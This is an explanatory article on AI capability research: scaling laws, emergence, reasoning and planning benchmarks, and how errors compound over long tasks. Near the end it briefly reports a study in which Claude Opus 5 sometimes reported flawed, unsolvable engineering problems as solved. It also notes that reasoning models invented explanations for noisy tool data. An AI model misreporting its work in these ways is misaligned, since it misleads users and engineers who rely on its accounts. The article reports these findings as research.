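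Du and colleagues replied with cases in which a threshold remained when they changed the scoring. On two collections of exam questions, their models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold was the same when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. They found a similar threshold on two sets of school mathematics problems, but used only the strict score for those.

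Random variation between training runs may explain much of what remains. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained hundreds of copies of each model size with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. At many sizes, the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the strict score with a continuous one, so the strict score had not created the split.

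Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined models of 14 million to 410 million parameters to see what changes at such a moment. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence from earlier in the text. The probability it gave the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply, at a different point in training for each random start. The jump coincided with the model learning where to direct its attention, for example to the previous token and to the place it should copy from. Copying these attention patterns from a version saved just after the jump into the version saved just before it produced most of the improvement. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and more reliably.

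These explanations are compatible, since each may apply to different tasks, but the evidence for the last one comes from small models. Nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading model to see how often they miss an ability by chance. For practical work, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number fails, so steady improvement in accuracy per digit can still suddenly make a system useful.

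### GPT-4.5 and the move to reasoning

In late 2024, several press reports described larger pretraining runs as disappointing. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and long a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters in November that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model. In April it announced that it would stop offering the model to developers because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks.

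OpenAI's published figures for GPT-4.5 show why a large pretrained model looked like poor value. GPT-4.5 scored about 37% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, an earlier general-purpose model. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87%. These results don't show that the scaling law for loss had failed, because the law predicts only a small fall in loss from ten times the compute, and OpenAI did not publish the model's size, training data and loss, which outsiders would need to check it.

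By then, developers were getting larger gains from two other uses of compute. They trained models with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and they let models use more compute while answering (inference compute) by producing longer chains of thought. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its first reasoning model, o1, scored higher with more reinforcement learning or more inference compute. A company pays for pretraining once and can spread the cost over every user, but it pays for a long chain of thought each time someone asks a question.

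Supporters of scaling can see these techniques as more scaling, since reasoning models still improve as developers spend more compute. On this view, developers only moved compute to where it improved models more, much as they had moved it from parameters to data after Chinchilla. Critics can see the techniques as a new method, because extrapolating from pretraining alone would not have predicted how good reasoning models became at mathematics.

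Both descriptions are accurate, but the critics' view matters for forecasting. The evidence that loss falls smoothly over several orders of magnitude comes from pretraining, and developers can't use it to predict the returns to reinforcement learning. They have to measure those returns separately, including on tasks that no program can check.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can show

No single benchmark can compare GPT-4 with the newest models, because tests that were hard in 2023 are now too easy and GPT-4 would have failed current tests entirely. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using a method called benchmark stitching, which gives each model a capability value and each benchmark a difficulty value that together best fit all the known scores. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale if other models' scores connect those benchmarks.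 The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) give the following values for leading models.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

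The index rose by about 16 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and by about 25 in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra. Progress on benchmarks therefore did not slow after the disappointment with pretraining. Epoch estimates that the acceleration began around April 2024, five months before OpenAI first showed o1, but dates fitted this way are imprecise. The index also doesn't show how much each of model size, reinforcement learning and inference compute contributed.

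An index also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that questions from widely used ones have leaked into training data. Stitching addresses saturation by adding harder tests, but leaked questions can still raise the scores it combines. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are short and easy to grade. If current methods lacked an ability that few benchmarks require, such as learning a job over several months, the index could keep rising without showing the gap.

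### Text, power and money

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. If developers split that increase evenly between model size and data, they need twice as much text each year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and projected that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

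The corrected scaling law leads to a similar estimate. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. That would take about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute, a level reached in nearly eight years if compute grows fourfold a year from 2022. Developers who train small models on extra text would reach the limit earlier. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but repeated passes eventually add little.

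Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, could help more in some areas than in others. If a model writes new articles from what it has already read, they can't contain a person's birthday that was missing from its training text. But a model that attempts a programming problem and runs the tests gains new information, because the tests show which attempts worked. Genewein and colleagues think that training on such interaction, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of text fairly smoothly. They don't measure how far this can go, and the case for it is easiest to make for tasks where results can be checked reliably.

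Limits on power and cost are harder to avoid. Each year, better chip performance per dollar multiplies compute by only about 1.5, and higher spending multiplies it by about another 2.5. Five more years of that spending growth would multiply annual hardware spending by almost 100. If chips gained energy efficiency only as fast as performance per dollar, electricity use would grow in the same proportion, and a site that draws one gigawatt today would need nearly 100 gigawatts. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that growth continues without major obstacles to the end of the decade, but equally possible that the current approach reaches its limits by then.

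Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the returns to all this compute are poor. Scaling laws, which people often cite as a success because they are so regular, describe a small improvement for a huge increase in resources. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues found, halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 50 times the compute, and halving it again takes 2,500 times the original amount. Ord has since made a related argument about reinforcement learning, where a model may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

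The usual reply is that people pay for what a model can do, and a small fall in loss may make a valuable task possible. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms, largely through many small changes, reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Combined with better chips and higher spending, this makes "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year.

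The Epoch index is consistent with both Ord's argument and the reply. It has recently risen by about 15 points a year, while effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. Progress has been steady, but it depends on inputs that grow exponentially. If spending stopped growing while chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, and the index would rise by about 10 points a year if the same relation held. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

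Existing abilities would still become cheaper even if building larger models brought poor returns. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year, even without further growth in investment. At a fourfold rate, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Systems that never reached human-level general performance could still spread to many uses that are too expensive for them now.

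## Experiments on reasoning

A high score on a mathematics benchmark can mean that a model has learned a general method, or that it saw many similar problems in training. To find out which, researchers change a problem's numbers, wording or length while keeping its logic the same. Someone who knows long multiplication can apply it to larger numbers, though they are likely to make more mistakes when there are more steps. If a model's score drops sharply after a change that shouldn't matter, it was probably relying on something other than the method.

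### Multiplication and school arithmetic

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied multi-digit multiplication and other tasks that require combining smaller steps. They represented each task as a graph of calculations. The calculations behind a model's correct answers appeared in training data much more often than those behind its wrong answers, which suggested that the model was matching pieces of calculations it remembered from training.

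They also proved that errors build up in long multiplication. To multiply by an n-digit number, a solver multiplies by each digit, then shifts and adds the n products. Suppose the model gets each product wrong with some fixed probability and always adds correctly. Wrong products rarely cancel out, so the chance of a wrong total approaches 100% as n grows, as it would for a person who never checks the working. With an independent 2% error rate per product, about 90% of five-digit problems would have no errors, but only 36% of 50-digit problems and 2% of 200-digit ones.

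Reasoning models still make these errors, though later work suggests a different cause. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers, and accuracy fell with length for all three. But when told to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, Flash did better than the stronger Pro model did with an ordinary prompt. Flash's network hadn't changed, so a limit on what it can express doesn't explain its earlier errors.

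Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, tested 25 models on altered versions of school math word problems. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of over 8,000 such problems, and rewrote each one 50 times with new names and numbers, which produced 50 sets of 100 questions. For one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points between the best and worst sets. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than on a typical set of variants, perhaps because the originals had leaked into their training data. For GPT-4o, however, the drop was negligible.

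Adding a clause that looked relevant but wasn't did more damage, cutting accuracy by up to 65%. For example, a question about how many loaves a bakery sold might mention that five of them were slightly burnt, and a careless solver would subtract five. Showing the models several worked examples of the same question did little to help. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were reproducing steps they had seen in training rather than reasoning logically.

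The evidence from changed numbers is weaker than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models, all open-weight. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 questions, so the answers are not independent, and a few unusual questions can produce an apparent drop. With a statistical model that allowed for this, only eight of the 20 showed a significant change. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried. They also found that the variants contained somewhat larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close, so the test partly measured arithmetic.

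Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the test with irrelevant clauses. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which is also based on *GSM-Symbolic*'s 100 questions, found that distracting text caused only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to collapse. The stronger models also coped with most changes of format and wording. Distraction is still a problem when models use tools, though. In *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), reasoning models were less robust to noisy information than other models in most settings, and they often invented explanations that made the noise seem sensible.

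### Apple's four puzzles

Another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could make larger without changing the rules. The models had no tools, and a simulator checked every move.

In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line must swap sides by sliding into the empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

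| Puzzle | What n counts | Moves in the shortest solution | Where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | Around 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | Around 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Actor and agent pairs | Roughly in proportion to n | Mostly from 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly in proportion to n | By about 30 blocks |

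Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored zero on the largest.

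As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Their mistakes were also inconsistent. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but fewer than 50 with 12. It almost always solved the five-disk version, which takes 31 moves, yet failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle, where it made its first mistake as early as the fourth move.

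Shojaee and colleagues were most surprised that giving the models an algorithm for solving Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping did not help. Following a known procedure should be easier than discovering one, so they concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding them. The Tower of Hanoi result is good evidence for this. The Checkers Jumping result is weaker evidence because the algorithm tries each possible move and backs out of dead ends, so the models still had to search for the solution.

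### Why a long solution can be easy

To move n disks, a solver moves the n − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

In the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, labelled A to C from smallest to largest, the solution has seven moves: A to peg 3, B to peg 2, A to peg 2, C to peg 3, A to peg 1, B to peg 3, A to peg 3. The smallest disk moves on every other turn and always goes round the pegs in the same direction. On the turns in between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disk where it is. A solver who knows this never has to look ahead, so although fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, choosing each move is no harder than with three.

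In River Crossing, the solver may have several possible boatloads at each turn, must check both banks after each crossing, and can easily reach a dead end. Eleven crossings may therefore take more planning than hundreds of moves in Tower of Hanoi.

Long solutions can still fail through small errors. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) models the same four puzzles by assuming that every move has the same independent chance of being wrong. If that chance is 5%, a solver would complete 31 Hanoi moves about 20% of the time and 255 moves about twice in a million attempts. At that rate it would also solve 57% of 11-move River Crossing puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed those while solving the 31-move Hanoi puzzle. Its chance of error per move must therefore have differed greatly between the two. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples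 of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. They acknowledge that this makes comparisons of difficulty across puzzles unreliable.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The quickest reply to Apple was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment whose author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that could not be solved.

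He also argued that Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the models' output limit. He conceded that most models failed before nine disks, well below the limit, and suggested that they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. When he asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. However, he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Programs for this puzzle are also common in textbooks, so a model could have remembered one.

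In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs, but they stood by their conclusions. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, long before a model could reach its output limit. Most River Crossing failures began at three pairs, which is solvable. They also rejected letting models use programs, which they compared to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand.

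*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for a few moves at a time, each time from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks, so the limit on the length of a single answer was not the main cause of the failures. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

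On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the size of a puzzle was a poor measure of how hard it was. The same model did very well even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle takes 197 crossings, but the method is simple. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, repeating until everyone is across, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a puzzle that has few solutions and needs careful planning.

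Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the Hanoi failures partly to limits of cognition. Raju and Netrapalli have a simpler explanation, which is that small errors in attention add up until they change a token. On their account, the probability of a fully correct answer to a task of length c is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function. If q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). With r at one in 10,000, accuracy would be 98% for a task of length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The model follows the same method throughout and its errors grow smoothly, even though a graph of these figures looks like a collapse.

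They tested the formula on eight tasks and three models with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the models a rule for which disk to move at each turn. Accuracy fell in the same way as in Apple's tests and fitted the formula's curve well. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model was switching methods as the numbers got longer. It worked once the prompt made the model use one fixed procedure.

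A good fit doesn't prove that noise in attention is the cause, since other kinds of accumulating error could produce a similar curve. It does show that the sudden drop isn't evidence of a sudden loss of reasoning, but it doesn't refute Apple's narrower finding that these models couldn't reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps. How much that matters depends on whether the model is allowed to use a computer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that reasoning models fail at rearrangement puzzles that an ordinary search program solves in under a tenth of a second, and recommends giving such work to tools. A model with a scaffold could do this in a job, so the failure is more serious for tasks that nobody can turn into a program.

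### Chain of thought on unfamiliar problems

Outsiders don't know exactly what data a leading model was trained on, so it is hard to tell whether a test problem is new to it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) avoided this by training small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so the researchers knew all the training data. They tested the models on tasks, lengths and formats that differed from those in training. Chain of thought worked on problems like the training ones but broke down as the differences grew. The researchers concluded that it reproduces patterns of reasoning from the training data and is a "brittle mirage" beyond them.

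The experiment shows that writing out steps doesn't by itself produce a general method. It can't show how far a leading model generalises, because that model has been trained on much of the world's writing and through reinforcement learning on many kinds of problem. A change of format that is absent from a small model's training data may be present in a large model's. Some of the small transformers that Zhao and colleagues trained to add did learn a general method.

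Writing out steps clearly helps large models on familiar kinds of problems. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best models can reliably follow a chain of only five or six linked facts if they have to answer immediately. This is roughly what one would expect from a network with a fixed number of layers.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

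Suppose a base model solves each of 10 problems on 10% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90% on seven of them but lowers it to zero on the other three. On the first attempt, the trained model solves an average of 63% of the problems, compared with 10% for the base model. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves all 10, while the trained model solves only seven. Training has made the model much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

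In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Across several families of models, the trained versions solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. The base models could also already produce the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, whereas distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, can add new ways of reasoning.

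Researchers at Nvidia argued the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual on a wider range of tasks, and reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model failed however many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) also argues that such training can add abilities. A model earns no reward for a problem it never solves, and a curriculum could get round this by starting with easier problems and moving on to harder ones.

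Apple's study has evidence for both sides. On MATH-500, an older benchmark, models with and without long reasoning reached similar pass@k scores when they used the same number of tokens. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems. Shojaee and colleagues could not tell whether the lead grew because the newer problems needed more reasoning or because the older ones had leaked into the training data. The reasoning models also did better on medium-sized puzzles.

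Pass@k is also hard to interpret when k is large. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. In principle, a language model gives some probability to every text that fits within its output limit, including every correct proof. A model that solves a problem once in a billion attempts can hardly be said to be able to solve it, but there is no agreed limit on how large k can be for a success to count as an ability.

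In practice, it may matter little whether a model gains new abilities or becomes more reliable at those it has. Someone who gets 100 answers from a model needs a way to find the correct one. A programmer may have tests that do this, but a lawyer usually doesn't. Raising the share of correct answers from one in 10 to nine in 10 can therefore make a system usable. There is some evidence that reliability also improves outside mathematics. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that reasoning models are less easily confused by misleading wording in tests about what other people believe, though it attributes most of the improvement to stronger models in general.

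If Yue and colleagues are right, progress towards human-level performance still depends on better pretraining or on distillation, which requires a stronger model to learn from. But if ProRL is right, developers can keep adding abilities wherever they can check the answers. Both results concern how developers train transformers, so neither rules out reaching human-level performance with that architecture.

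### Whether it counts as reasoning

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) surveys many such errors and tries to organise them, but leaves open whether language models reason. Its co-author Peiyang Song went further in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, saying that scaling alone was unlikely to fix every failure and that human-level reasoning might need new architectures and better world models. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that chain of thought is next-token prediction made to look like reasoning.

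A collection of failures is useful to people who want to fix them, but it is weak evidence about models' limits because it mixes models of different ages and doesn't show how often each error occurs in use. Nanni's description of how a model produces its output is correct, but we can't infer from it which problems the model can solve.

Kempt and Lavie make the opposing case in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026). They argue that a model that writes out steps, tests them and corrects itself is doing one part of what people do when they reason, even if it doesn't understand the concepts as people do. They think the term "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that recombine words without understanding them, suited earlier language models but leads people to underestimate reasoning models, which can use their own intermediate results.

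They accept much of the critics' evidence. They say that models lack common sense and that their reasoning is brittle because they have no experience of the physical world. They also discuss Felin and Holweg's argument that people reason from theories about causes, which tell them that some events are impossible, while a model has only patterns in data. They answer that models can already do so much that reasoning differently from people doesn't show that they are less able. Kempt and Lavie could therefore agree with the survey on every test result. The disagreement is mainly about the word "reasoning". An employer would care more about how often the errors occur and whether anyone can catch them.

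### What models of late 2026 still get wrong

AI models have become much better at exact calculation but still make errors. *Compute the Interactions, Not the Attributes* (2026) tested Anthropic's 5.5 models on the traditional Chinese calendar, in which day names repeat every 60 days. With little reasoning and no reference facts, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 97.7% and Sonnet 5.5 97.6%, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 averaged 90.2% and got 29% of the day names wrong. With the facts supplied, all three scored at least 95% in every category, and the few remaining errors came from misquoting the facts.

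Logic puzzles that need search have also become easier for models. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking solved 6% of puzzles in one attempt, and Opus 4.6 solved 27%. When Opus 4.6 could check its work and try again, it solved 33%. Those figures are from early 2026, and newer models answer most questions on some tests of research mathematics. For example, GPT-6 Astra answered 91 out of 100 questions correctly in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026).

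A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5, a model from 2025, judged 99.6% of 256 classic syllogisms correctly when they used ordinary words, and all of them when they used long random symbols. But it gave a wrong explanation for 16 of its correct judgements in the word version and about a tenth of those in the symbol version.

Newer models can also fail to act on a problem they have noticed. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) paired solvable problems with flawed versions that have no valid solution. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a fourth. With results this variable, one run isn't enough to judge a model. The variation would also worry an engineer, who needs to know whenever a design can't work.

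Errors still grow with the number of steps in other settings, including the simulated physical worlds of *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where GPT-6 Astra's scores fall as more stages have to connect. But nobody seems to have published a rerun of Apple's four puzzles or the irrelevant-clause test on models from the second half of 2026, so it is unclear whether those failures remain. The dispute over reinforcement learning is harder to update, because outsiders need the base versions of leading models to compare pass@k before and after training, and companies rarely release them.

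## Experiments on planning and on long tasks

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into a desired one, where each action is possible when its turn comes. Carrying out a plan is a different skill. A system might devise a good plan but make a mistake on the fortieth step, or follow someone else's plan perfectly without being able to devise one. Apple's puzzles tested both skills at once, which is one reason people drew such different conclusions from them.

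### Blocksworld in disguise

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests with problems from research on automated planning. Its best-known domain is Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem that was also one of Apple's four puzzles. A robot hand can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. A program can check any plan by applying these rules to each action in turn. The researchers first tested GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3, and even GPT-4 did poorly on most of the tests.

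A variant called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but changes the words. "Attack" means picking up a block from the table, and "succumb" means putting it down. In the wording that *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reproduces, a solver can attack an object only if "province", "planet" and "harmony" hold, which mean that the block has nothing on it, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. A conventional planning program would solve both versions equally easily, because its method doesn't depend on what the words mean. Language models before o1 solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems.

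OpenAI's o1 did much better, solving 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery problems in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). When the researchers replaced the names with random strings, it solved 37.3%, while earlier models had scored zero. The 600 problems were small, with three to five blocks and plans of two to 16 steps.

The researchers had just made up the random strings, so o1 can't have remembered those solutions and must have worked out some plans from the rules. But it did worse with random strings than with blocks, so it didn't rely on the rules alone. It also didn't seem to search systematically, since the length of its reasoning didn't correspond to the number of possibilities a search would have to examine.

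Kambhampati argues that LLMs can't plan by themselves but can help a larger system to plan. In his LLM-Modulo arrangement, the model proposes a plan and a separate program checks it. If an action breaks a rule, the program reports the error and the model tries again. If the checker's rules are correct, any plan that passes is valid, so the model's mistakes take extra time but don't reach the user. If o1 had a 37.3% chance of solving each random-string problem on every attempt, five attempts would solve about 90% of them. The gain would be smaller if it kept failing on the same problems.

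The approach depends on someone writing the rules down. That takes a few lines for Blocksworld, but nobody has a complete set of rules for planning a product launch. Where a good checker exists, current methods already work much this way. For example, a scaffold can run a program's tests and return the error messages to the model. So even if Kambhampati is right about the model alone, his claim may not limit what the whole system can do.

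### Two planning abilities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked whether planning is a single ability. They used ACPBench-Hard, a newer benchmark with 1,040 questions of eight types, and tested models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families with up to 27 billion parameters. The models answered immediately or with a chain of thought, and most also worked in a scaffold that let them keep notes on the situations they had explored. This formula gave the best balance between fitting the results and staying simple:

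p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 95% chance on one part and a 20% chance on the other answers correctly only 19% of the time.

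Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning from structural enumeration. Operational reasoning covers judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. Structural enumeration means surveying every situation that could arise, for example to tell whether any sequence of actions can reach a goal. Operational reasoning improved with model size and chain of thought, but structural enumeration hardly changed with either, and the note-keeping scaffold didn't help. On the hardest type of question, which concerned actions that can never become possible, models were right about 3% of the time when they had to produce the answer themselves and about 66% when they could choose from a list.

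To locate the weakness, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B extra help with questions about which facts could ever become true. It got 56.9% right with an ordinary chain of thought and 70.0% when they supplied a full list of what was reachable. It got only 35.4% when it had to write a program to make the list, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly or searched it incorrectly. Across all question types, the model answered correctly whenever its program produced a correct list.

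These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that larger proprietary ones might behave differently. Claude Opus improved greatly from one version to the next on the logic puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, which need search, and this suggests that they might. A model that programs well would also make fewer mistakes in describing the problem, and could then leave the enumeration to an ordinary search program. The flat results for structural enumeration are a reason to test leading models for the same weakness, but they don't show that those models have it.

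### The argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun has a more general argument against LLMs on long tasks. In a talk in March 2023, he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it. Suppose a model takes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. With a 1% error rate, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. LeCun uses the argument to support building a different kind of system.

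The arithmetic is correct, but real models don't have to fit its assumptions. A badly chosen token rarely ruins an answer, because an answer can be worded in many ways, and a reasoning model can notice a mistake and go back. If it corrects 90% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. Over 1,000 steps, the chance is again about 37%. Correcting a fixed 90% of errors therefore lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, but that chance still falls as tasks get longer.

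Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to make an optimistic point. The number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing a task of about 693. The improvement would look negligible on a benchmark of single steps. This partly answers Toby Ord's complaint that scaling yields small gains at great cost, because a small gain per step can make a large difference on a long task.

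### Carrying out a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues then tested execution without planning. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan, and the dictionary held all the knowledge the task required.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that were just as good at a single step, so greater size made the models more reliable on a task that required no extra knowledge.

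Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. To find out why, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, but the models made more mistakes at that turn as the researchers inserted more wrong answers.

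Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because pretraining teaches a model to produce likely continuations, and another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes. Making models larger did not eliminate the effect. However, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason did not show it, even when every earlier answer in their input was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have helped by rewarding correct answers instead of likely continuations. The reasoning models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the input helped ordinary models too.

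The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single answer while being right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Large models answering without a chain of thought | No more than 6 |

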